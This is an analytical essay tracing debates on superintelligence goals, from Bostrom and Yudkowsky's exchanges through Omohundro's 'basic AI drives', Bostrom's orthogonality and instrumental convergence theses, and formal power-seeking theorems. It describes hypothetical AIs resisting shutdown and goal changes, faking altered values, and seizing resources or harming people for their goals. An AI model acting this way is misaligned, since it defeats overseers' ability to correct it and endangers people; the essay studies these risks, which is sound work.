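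The first of Bostrom's two objections was that the argument works only for a machine that already knows something about V. If the machine knew nothing about V, objective values might, for all it knew, condemn the search itself. If the search was as likely to be worth −100 as +100, its expected value would be zero. Yudkowsky had claimed some such knowledge two days earlier, when he wrote that joy was more likely to be good than pain and that higher intelligence was more likely to lead to the best future. But he distrusted his own survival instinct because evolution had produced it, and evolution also produced people's preference for joy over pain. He did not explain why a machine should trust that preference but not the survival instinct.

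Bostrom's second objection was that a rational agent maximises expected utility according to its present preferences. Someone who most wants to play the video game Duke Nukem is not irrational to do so, even if it may be ignoble. This undermines the zero in the formula. A machine that wants to prove theorems still prefers a world with more theorems even if no objective values exist, so it would lose something by giving up mathematics to search for such values.

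That evening Yudkowsky set objective morality aside and made a more radical claim: "SIs [superintelligences] probably don't have goal systems, period." He thought any mind able to reason about its own reasoning could make choices without initial goals, and that goals as separate mental objects were an accident of human design. He argued that choices follow from knowledge, so they change as intelligence grows, though perhaps only very slightly. He called an absolutely constant goal system "a chimera".

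Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, which requires a purpose but not emotions. A shrewd military commander can do the job without feeling anything, but has to know that the aim is to defeat the enemy.

The two claims are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky was describing how a mind might be built and Bostrom was describing what it does. A chess program can play to win even if no part of it contains a written instruction to win. Similarly, a machine that reliably turns rock into computers is just as worrying if its designers can't identify a component called a goal. But Bostrom's argument does not show that a machine's purpose stays the same as its intelligence grows. Yudkowsky's third decimal place could also matter if a tiny change in priorities determined whether the machine spared the Earth.

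### Building in a desire to keep people alive

In December 1998, Bostrom thought that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge was "a different question", as some very intelligent and very wicked people show. He therefore proposed that the makers of a superintelligence define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual development into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it (Bostrom, 1998).

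Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human" and imagined that under too rigid a definition, people would live almost forever in a machine's care, screaming the whole time and forbidden to upload or even relieve their boredom. He thought errors in the original goals would either cancel out or compound, and that nobody could tell where the compounding would end. He wanted programmers to build an AI that would "seek out *correct* answers, not a particular set of answers".

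This is a good objection to writing down a definition and making it permanent. Bostrom responded by proposing safeguards, such as a clause that let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other laws. In February Billy Brown described a different kind of error. An AI might extend a rule against harming humans to all living things, combine it with permission to use force against murderers, and blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom suggested giving the machine a desire to interpret its values as its human creators intended. He thought this would be easier with a superintelligence than with a simpler AI, because people could state its values in ordinary language.

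Bostrom's proposal requires the machine to want to follow its makers' intentions. A superintelligence would surely understand what they meant by "do not harm humans", but Bostrom himself distinguishes recognising good from being motivated by it, and the same distinction applies to intentions. The makers have to instil this motivation before the machine is too powerful to correct, when it may still understand language poorly. The proposal replaces a long list of values with a single one, so there are fewer chances for error, but getting that one right matters more.

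Yudkowsky also objected on moral grounds. He thought it would be wrong to ensure that superintelligences were kind to people, because this could stop them from doing something better. Bostrom replied that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood. He would favour human survival even if that were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". He added that even on Yudkowsky's view, sparing people was sensible moral insurance in case human life turned out to have great value.

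Yudkowsky accepted something like this policy for himself. He said he would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but was content to let transhumans make their own judgements. Later in March, he wrote that he would not use people "for spare atoms" under any conditions, because a fallible mind willing to do so under some conditions was too likely to do it by mistake. But he expected a superintelligence, including the one he wanted to build, to lose this kind of restraint because it would no longer have the weaknesses that justified it.

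Yudkowsky was willing to take that risk because he thought the alternatives were worse. In the post where he called people's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip", he also judged this chance to be about ten times that of all other happy outcomes combined. In December he had given only a 1% chance that coercions could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. These figures depend on his view of morality. If something draws every intelligent mind towards the right goals, and nobody knows whether those goals favour people, even odds are a reasonable guess. If there is no such pull, an AI whose goals nobody chose will spare people only if the goals it happens to acquire include doing so, and there is no reason to put the chance of that at half.

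### Yudkowsky's change of mind

By March 2000 Yudkowsky wanted a "Sysop" (system operator), a trusted superintelligence that would keep people safe from one another. He was arguing with den Otter and a list member called sayke, who preferred to escape or become Powers themselves. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a thousand people tried to become Powers and fought one another, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning. He thought a Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, which was still 300 times as high.

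Sayke suggested that the one thing people could understand about an omniscient AI was its need for resources. Yudkowsky agreed that the Sysop would need resources, but said it would need them to make humans happy. Consuming the humans to get those resources was "not valid logic even for SHRDLU", an early AI program that moved toy blocks around. He also thought it was a mistake to expect the machine to feel possessive, because humans have many emotions about ownership and a seed AI would have none of them unless somebody put them there.

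The first point is sound if the machine's goal is to make existing people happy. If its goal is to produce human happiness in general, it might do better to replace them with people who are easier to please. The second point removes only one motive for taking things. A machine that does not care who owns the Earth can still use it up for a project. So Yudkowsky's argument shows that people would be safe only if the makers succeed in giving the Sysop the right purpose. Bostrom had proposed something close to this in 1998.

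*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) came even closer to this view. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean that AIs able to make real-world plans act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. He assumed that nobody could forcibly constrain such an AI, and that no method should rely on it having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He roughly summarized friendliness as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

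Yudkowsky still hoped that the AI could correct its makers. A "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was. But he now wanted any real Friendly AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including how independent of them they meant it to become. Two years earlier, Bostrom had suggested giving an AI the desire to follow its creators' intentions. Yudkowsky still objected to rigid definitions, but no longer to building in a purpose.

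He later judged this period harshly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008 on the site Read the Sequences, he described his 2001 self as fighting a rearguard action against the truth. He had repaired his plans as others challenged them but never admitted that he had been wrong. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* names his more embarrassing error as "a mysterious view of morality", and *That Tiny Note of Discord* identifies the flaw in his old argument as the assumption that if something is right, there must be an argument for it that would compel any mind.

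According to a LessWrong rerun of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the turning point for Eliezer Yudkowsky came when he imagined an optimization process, which is anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, good or bad. Natural selection, for example, has shaped parasites as thoroughly as the eyes of their hosts. If a superintelligence is a powerful process of this kind, more intelligence makes it better at reaching its goals but gives it no reason to replace them with kinder ones.

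Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008) contains the best-known statement of the danger: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." He was describing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, which would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, which would be fatal to people unless the goal specifically took account of what happened to living things. Yudkowsky asked people to redirect their links from *Creating Friendly AI* to this chapter.

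In 1998 Yudkowsky already thought that an indifferent machine could kill people, but he treated this as one possible outcome among several, which people could do little to change and perhaps had no right to. By 2008 he thought it would happen by default, and that the makers had to prevent it by getting the machine's goals right. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) discusses how to ensure that AI operates safely as it approaches human intelligence.

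Bostrom may have won the argument about goals without settling how likely a bad outcome is. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticised the position of Yudkowsky's institute in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his summary, the institute held that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and that the resulting mind, like the vast majority of possible minds, will probably not fit human values well enough to keep people around. He thought this made sense given the premises, but he did not accept them.

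One reason to doubt the last premise is that engineers try to build machines that do what people want, and discard many that don't. Even if most possible minds would be dangerous, most of those that people build might not be. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that these efforts fail often enough, or badly enough, to be fatal. He summarised his view in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016), saying that advanced AI "is not automatically nice" and by default does harmful things. Caplan sided with Hanson on takeoff and saw no reason to find Yudkowsky's scenarios plausible.

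### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

Some people still think that greater intelligence leads to better values. Their best argument starts from what a superintelligence would know about other minds, and does not rely on mysterious moral truths. The philosopher David Pearce describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a "God-like perspective-taking faculty", which lets it grasp how things are for others. The argument is that anyone who knows what agony feels like knows that it is bad, and that it is no less bad when it happens to somebody else. A mind that knew everyone's agony as well as it knew its own would therefore have the same reason to prevent all of it, and a mind that was indifferent to others' agony would have to be ignorant of what that agony is like.

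The weak step in the argument is from knowing what others feel to caring about it. A con artist understands other people's perspectives very well and uses that knowledge to rob them. A defender could answer that the con artist predicts the victim's distress without sharing it, and so does not fully know it. But a machine that only predicts distress might still be able to take the planet apart. If full-spectrum minds are benevolent because they feel what others feel, people would be safe only if they built such a mind first, and they would need some way to tell it from a machine that only predicts feelings.

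Benevolence might not protect people in their present form either. Pearce (2019) doubts in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that a benevolent superintelligence would want to keep humans, whom he calls "omnivorous killer apes", as they are now. A machine that cared equally about every creature that can suffer would have no special loyalty to humans and might give priority to the animals they eat. Similarly, the objective good that Yudkowsky imagined in 1998 might have required humanity's atoms.

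*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010), was a direct reply to the hope that intelligence would automatically make an AI benevolent. Fox and Shulman examined three ways in which intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. Treating people well might be useful to the AI, the AI might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each was either insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design and the right conditions.

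*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Fox said that benevolence adopted because it is useful depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

A lasting disposition is more promising, because an AI that had really become kind would stay kind after people lost their power over it. RatioBot would accept a new list of goals if people could read its old list and switch it off. But people would have to be able to read the AI's values reliably, because an AI that could display a false list would do better to keep its old goals and pretend they had changed.

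Fox and Shulman doubted that an AI would come to value people for their own sake, even though humans sometimes do, because an AI would usually see that giving up its present goals made them less likely to be achieved. Bostrom had made this argument in February 1999. He later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

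The reply is strongest when the machine has clear final goals and controls its own redesign. It is weaker when the machine's goals conflict, since the machine might settle the conflict in favour of people. The optimists have some support from human history, since many societies abolished slavery after long moral argument. But those arguments worked on humans who already had some sympathy and sense of fairness. An AI with neither would learn from the same arguments what people find persuasive, but would have no reason to agree.

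### The reunion debate

Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, two other prominent members of the old Extropians list, joined Yudkowsky and More in their debate on 9 January 2026. Mindplex Magazine's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a transhumanist, reports the discussion from the transhumanist side.

More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AI could help prevent it. The strength of this argument depends on how risky it is to build advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. Even if AI would end all these deaths at once, and only people now alive count, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points.

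Yudkowsky thought the risk was far larger than that. He repeated that an AI does not have to hate people to kill them, and gave the example of a machine that makes paperclips. Both he and Sandberg said they might have invented the example. He no longer thinks anyone knows how to build a friendly AI, and he regards Friendly AI as a failed project because developers have turned to systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it set off a conventional war.

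According to Mindplex Magazine, other participants thought today's language models might help build a more transparent AI. They also preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and for unrelated reasons, all three fail once in a thousand attempts. But a superintelligence would look for a weakness that all three shared, so the combined risk could be much closer to one in ten.

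The participants also discussed enhancing human brains so that people could keep up with AI, as More and den Otter had recommended in 1999. Yudkowsky was sceptical. Vita-More told the others, "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," and added that they were not aligned with one another either. The magazine's writer took this as a sign that people and AIs could also live with some disagreement. But the four debaters all need the same air and food, and none of them could take the planet apart.

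## How the argument about atoms became instrumental convergence

In 1999, Bostrom answered an email by telling Brown that a superintelligence might kill everyone for atoms that would leave it only slightly better off. He did not say which machines would do this or what they would use the atoms for. Over the next seventeen years, he and others started with stories about machines with harmless goals, then turned the remark into a general thesis about capable machines, and later into theorems.

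### The Riemann hypothesis and the paperclips

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described a scenario that a sceptic might raise, in which people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and it exterminates humanity in the course of turning the whole solar system into computing hardware. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits a similar story to Minsky, in which a machine consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search for a proof more efficiently. Both machines act as they do because more computers give them a better chance of finding a proof, not because they are hostile to people.

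Yudkowsky told the story in 2001 to answer it. He thought it shocked audiences only because everyone, including the sceptic, already knew that exterminating people was unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, he argued, it would know this too. But Bostrom had pointed out in 1998 that recognising what is good differs from being motivated by it, so the programmers would also have to make the AI act on what it understood.

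A machine cannot know beforehand how long a proof will take to find, so it has a reason to gather more computers than it turns out to need. Finding the proof completes that task, but a machine built to make paperclips can always make another. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He first used it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Later in the paper, he used it as an example of what a well-meaning team might build if it made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

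Bostrom still thought careful makers could avoid this accident. He wanted them to give the first superintelligence a philanthropic top goal, which he expected it to keep. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built one as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnological weapons. His paperclip example shows that one arbitrary goal could be fatal, but not how many other goals would be.

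### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro answered that almost all of them would be, unless designers took precautions. *The Basic AI Drives*, published in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in March 2008, his main example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

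The robot has a strong reason to improve itself, because a more efficient algorithm makes it better at every later game. A change that subtly altered its goals would also last, and would be harmful by its present standards, so the robot would want to study its own design closely before changing it. Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent self-modification by denying the robot access to its code, or even by making it feel sick at the thought of changing itself, because it could build a second machine to do the calculations it could not do itself.

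Self-improvement would also make the robot more consistent. Someone might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and pay $10 for each move to a city they prefer. After three moves they would be back where they started and $30 poorer. According to the expected utility theorem, a result in economics, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximised the average utility it expected. Competitors punish only the inconsistencies they notice, but Omohundro thought a machine that could inspect its own mind would look for all of them and remove any that didn't take too many resources to fix.

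The robot would then protect its utility function, because if it came to prefer checkers, it would play less chess. Bostrom's RatioBot left its list of values alone for the same reason. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A machine might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own utility function, delete parts of the function to save storage space, or adopt a costly desire for revenge and show it to others as a deterrent. The robot would also guard against corrupting its own measure of success. It gains nothing by typing a higher number into its record of wins unless its goal is a high number in the record, in which case it can stop playing chess altogether.

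Self-protection follows more directly. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent people from turning it off, because it plays no chess while it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. The argument shows that the machine has a reason to stay on, but not how strong that reason is. A machine whose only goal is to win today's game has no reason to prevent people from unplugging it tomorrow.

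*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the fullest account of what the chess robot might do. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also needs computers to run on and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into other machines and rob banks. Nearly every goal requires space, time, matter and energy, and an agent can usually do better with more of them. Some of these resources belong to people, and the robot could get them through trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder. Because it cares only about chess, it will compare these methods only by how much they gain and how many resources they use.

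The robot would also try to use every joule and atom efficiently, moving resources between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in any of them. This efficiency would give it more to gain from taking other people's property, because the more chess it can play with each joule, the more it benefits from getting another.

The robot's best way to get money depends on its circumstances. A robot that would probably be caught and dismantled after robbing a bank might earn its money honestly, and Shulman made a similar point in 2010 about AIs that could not be confident of defeating humanity. Omohundro likened the robot to a human sociopath. By his figures, sociopaths are 4% of the population and 20% of prisoners. Since even the United States imprisons less than 1% of its people, fewer than one sociopath in twenty is in prison, so most of them either keep the law or break it without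 going to jail. Omohundro recommended building AI systems with cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them. Laws restrain sociopaths because the police are stronger than any one of them, but the police might not be stronger than a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's institute soon used the drives to restate the argument about atoms. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that a superintelligence might harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. They argued that people would be unlikely to survive if it found uses for that energy that served its goals better than supporting human life. On this version, people could die even if they were of some use to the machine.

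### Bostrom's two theses

The idea got its present name from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The thesis can therefore be true even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, because a machine might be excellent at planning but lack something else that full rationality requires. Even if Yudkowsky was right in 1998 that morality is a matter of truth, people would not be safe from every superintelligence.

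The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means. It holds that there are instrumental values whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five:

- survival
- keeping the same final goals
- better reasoning and more knowledge
- better technology
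- more resources

Bostrom's list is close to Omohundro's, but he disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that someone might resist through willpower. He noted that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The orthogonality thesis means that a superintelligence need not care about people, and the convergence thesis means that it may still threaten them even if its goal has nothing to do with them. An AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi has a reason to acquire unlimited matter to build computers and to remove anyone who might stop it. But we can't infer from orthogonality how likely engineers are to build a machine that is indifferent to people.

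Bostrom also answered the suggestion that a superintelligence without rivals would seek only enough computers to run its mind. He replied that it could use more to think faster or for longer, keep backups or build defences, and that these uses could take up far more than one planet. Expansion would also require far fewer resources once a machine could build a probe that copied itself, because launching a single probe could be enough to colonise much of the universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to protect the planet and work out how best to arrange it.

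Impatience might not stop an AI from launching probes either. Suppose it values each year's results at 90% of the previous year's. Today it would value the results of a probe launched a century from now at less than 0.003% of their eventual value, but it would apply the same discount to the resources used for the launch. If the probe will be worth launching then, it is worth including in the plan now.

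Bradbury's argument from diminishing returns is weaker against this argument than it was against Leitl's. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to keep checking that there really were 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue if it gave up nothing it valued by checking. That condition is hard to meet, because an AI with even a slight preference for using fewer resources would stop once another check was worth less to it than the matter and energy involved.

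He attached several limits to the thesis:

- A machine without cheap ways to gather resources or turn them into something useful may do better to use what it has.
- A machine with powerful rivals may find that they have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom wrote that the strategic complications of such rivalry were not yet fully understood and might be important qualifications.
- Greater intelligence is not always worth its price. The sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain.
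- An agent might change even its final goals, for instance to convince others that it will keep a bargain.
- Knowing what a superintelligence would want as a means does not tell anyone which plan it would choose to get it.

The last of these limits also narrows Vinge's claim that nobody could know a superhuman mind. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare such a mind to a strong chess program. A weak player can't predict the program's next move, but can predict that it will win.

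The words "wide range" and "many" leave open how many agents the thesis covers and how far they would go. An agent may have some reason to acquire resources but stronger reasons not to. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges using the thesis as a premise in arguments that AI will seek power.

### A model of regions and resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, both then at Yudkowsky's institute, wanted to state the conditions exactly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions and give one agent a pool of resources. Region i is in some state sᵢ, such as a forest or a field of solar panels. At each step the following happens:

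1. The agent divides its resources among the regions and may keep some in reserve. It can't use the same resource in two regions at once.
2. In each region it chooses one of the actions that the resources there make possible. It can always choose to do nothing, which requires no resources.
3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends on its old state and the agent's action.
4. Each region returns resources to the pool. The agent may get back more than it put in, or less.

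A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology that makes new actions possible. The agent may be unable to affect a distant region, for example, until it has the resources for the journey. When the agent stops, it judges the result by adding up the value it places on the final state of each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Such a region cannot affect the total directly, so the agent's only reason to act in it is to get resources for use elsewhere.

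Suppose people live in region H and the agent has a factory in region F. The agent values only paperclips in F, and each takes one unit of energy to make. It starts with 10 units and must spend 4 on equipment before it can get energy out of H.

| Energy it can extract from H | Paperclips if it leaves H alone | Paperclips if it strips H | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units | 10 | 10 − 4 + 9 = 15 | Strips H |
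| 3 units | 10 | 10 − 4 + 3 = 9 | Leaves H alone |

The agent is equally indifferent to people in both cases. People survive in the second because their region would yield too little to justify the equipment.

Now suppose the agent does care about H, and values leaving it untouched as much as 8 paperclips. If it can extract 9 units by using 4, leaving H alone is worth 18 and stripping it is worth 15, so it leaves H alone. But if better equipment lets it extract 20 units by using the same 4, stripping H is worth 26. A mild preference for people protects them only until the agent can gain enough by taking what they have.

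The theorems in Benson-Tilsen and Soares generalise this reasoning. They concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that gives back the resources it uses and produces new ones. If an agent is indifferent to a region and could get a cheap lunch there with resources that its best plan leaves idle, at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If the region's resources would also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every best plan takes some. This is also true of an agent that cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

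Solar panels are the paper's example of a cheap lunch, though they fit the idea better than the formal definition, which requires every step to return what it used. Panels, like the equipment in H, use energy first and return it later. The agent's choice in the table follows from comparing the totals and doesn't depend on the theorems.

The theorems also don't show that an agent would strip a region of its resources. An agent that removed one useful stone and left the rest alone would satisfy them. For the stronger conclusion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values.

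Suppose H contains 0110, F contains 0000, and the agent values only 1s in F. If it leaves H alone, it has to burn two cells of F to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four cells of H, it can turn F into 1111, so it destroys H completely. In general, the agent burns all the cells of a region it is indifferent to, or all but one, if the other regions contain enough 0s to use up the energy.

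Caring about H does not protect it either. Suppose H starts as 0110, F already contains 1111, and the agent values 1s equally in both regions. The agent burns the first cell of H and uses the energy to change the last, which leaves one destroyed cell and three 1s. People who lived in H and liked the pattern 0110 would lose it to a machine that also valued their region, but for its 1s. This supports Yudkowsky's old worry about a machine that kept people alive under the wrong definition of "human". However, the result partly follows from the model's assumptions, because no cell in the Bit Universe is worth more to the agent if it stays as it was. An agent that valued leaving H untouched, like the one with the 8 paperclips, could behave differently.

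The Earth's surface would be attractive by this standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day for each square metre of land, and about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in the living matter on it. If a square metre of solar panel takes 10⁹ joules to make and captures a fifth of the light, it recovers that energy in 500 days, and everything it collects afterwards is gain. Richer resources in space would not change this calculation, as Soares argued again in 2023.

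### What the assumptions exclude

Each of the early positions conflicts with some assumption in the model or its theorems.

| Assumption | Early position it excludes |
|---|---|
| The agent can act in every region at once | Nielsen's separate niche, and the idea that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because they preferred to live elsewhere |
| Only the final state counts, so waiting costs nothing | Brown's view that a very fast mind would not bother with bulk matter |
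| More resources make a better result possible | Bradbury's view that a superintelligence would soon have little use for more |
| The agent's values never change | Yudkowsky's view in 1998 that a superintelligence would replace its given goals with the right ones |
| One agent plans, and can predict how everything else will respond | Hanson's hope that machines would restrain one another by law, and Moravec's and Leitl's expectation that competition would decide the outcome |

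The theorems exclude Bradbury's position by assumption, so they do not refute it. He could accept all of them and reply that his machine already had all the computing power it could use. The first assumption is safer, because a machine that can build more machines can work in many places. Still, the condition about idle resources leaves some room for a separate niche early on. If a new superintelligence has ten robots and each would produce more on an asteroid than on the Earth, it sends all ten to the asteroids. Using the Earth becomes worthwhile once the superintelligence has robots to spare.

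The assumption of a single planner is the hardest to defend in the world Hanson and Moravec had in mind. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the planner has a general way to predict the results of its actions. They also note that no real machine can find the best of all possible plans, and that their agent stands outside the world it acts on. The model can represent the agent's death only crudely, as a state after which its actions have no effect, so it is much more informative about resources than about survival.

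Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the result. Engineers could give a machine goals that make it treat people's region well, or they could avoid building machines that maximise anything. An old proposal for the second approach is to build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that such an agent might accept a plan to build a powerful maximiser, since that would almost certainly produce a good enough outcome.

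### Cooperation as a convergent drive

Mark Waser, another AI researcher, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same kind of reasoning in 2008. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares report, he argued that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". An attractor is a state towards which a system tends to move. Cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, so in Waser's view they are convergent too, and intelligent machines would have to become ethical to succeed.

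His premise fits Bostrom's definition well. Even Omohundro's chess robot needs good opponents, which gives it a reason to keep some chess players alive until it can build better ones. But the value of cooperation depends on how strong the other side is. In the two-region example, suppose the people in H would pay the agent 6 units of energy, after its costs, for some service. Trade would then bring it 16 paperclips, while stripping H for 9 units at a cost of 4 would bring 15, so it trades. If the agent grows stronger and the cost of stripping H falls to 1, it gets 18 paperclips by taking everything, even though its goal and the people's offer haven't changed.

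Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore accept Waser's claim only while trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. They think this is a reasonable assumption if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity. Bostrom warned that an AI that cooperated for instrumental reasons would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better without them. Waser could reply that a machine surrounded by other powerful machines would never reach that point, but that is Hanson's balance-of-power argument again, and it depends on the machines including people in their bargains.

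Even with the attractor, Waser thought people would have to teach machines to be nice to them, and why they should be. His later paper *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* warned that a machine with a badly designed self could threaten humanity's existence, and considered giving machines moral emotions that they could not rewrite, just as people cannot rewrite theirs. Such emotions could keep a machine cooperating after it had stopped gaining from cooperation, so people's safety would then depend on its design rather than on an instrumental reason to cooperate.

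## Whether theorems show that capable agents seek power

Bostrom's thesis did not specify how many goals would favour survival and gathering resources. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to count them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proved that in many settings a perfectly rational agent would keep its options open under most of the goals it could have. Critics had argued that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them, and a proof that assumes no instincts would answer that objection.

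### Power as a range of options

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. It has four parts:

- The world is always in one of a finite number of states.
- In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several.
- A reward function gives each state a number, which represents how much the agent's goal favours being there.
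- A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards. Turner and colleagues kept the world fixed and let the reward function vary. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

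POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total the agent can earn from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it enters a hallway that leads to B, C and D, and stays forever in whichever it picks. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, because the agent can choose the best of three, and the best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1).

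### Counting the goals

Now suppose the agent is so patient that only the end state matters to it, and that its goal gives 10, 6, 3 and 0 points to the four end states in some order. There are 24 such goals. The first row below shows one, and each of the other rows swaps A's points with those of another end state.

| Goal | A | B | C | D | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Left |
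| Swap A and B | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| Swap A and C | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Swap A and D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Right |

Six of the 24 goals put A first. Each yields three goals that favour going right, and no two yield the same one, so 18 goals favour right and 6 favour left. For any list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left, which is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". Their theorems extend the argument to any world where the options on one side, after some relabelling, include a copy of the options on the other.

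If one option represents being switched off, most goals favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with the video game Pac-Man, where a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single game-over screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of outcomes. They concluded that patient optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

This depends on patience. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, and is equally likely to prefer A or the hallway. Distance matters too. In another of their examples, one road leads to a place with a power of 3/4 and a second road to a place with a power of 2/3, but the first road is best for only a third of goals. This happens if the agent can stay at the first place or go on from there to two others that the second road reaches sooner. The first road is then worth taking only if the first place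 is the best of the three. Turner writes in his post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that some powerful states are "just too out-of-the-way".

### What the count leaves out

The theorems count possible goals, not the machines that people build. A designer who wants a machine that accepts being switched off can pick one of the six goals that favour going left. If designers succeeded 99% of the time and their mistakes fell evenly on all 24 goals, fewer than one machine in a hundred would go right. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

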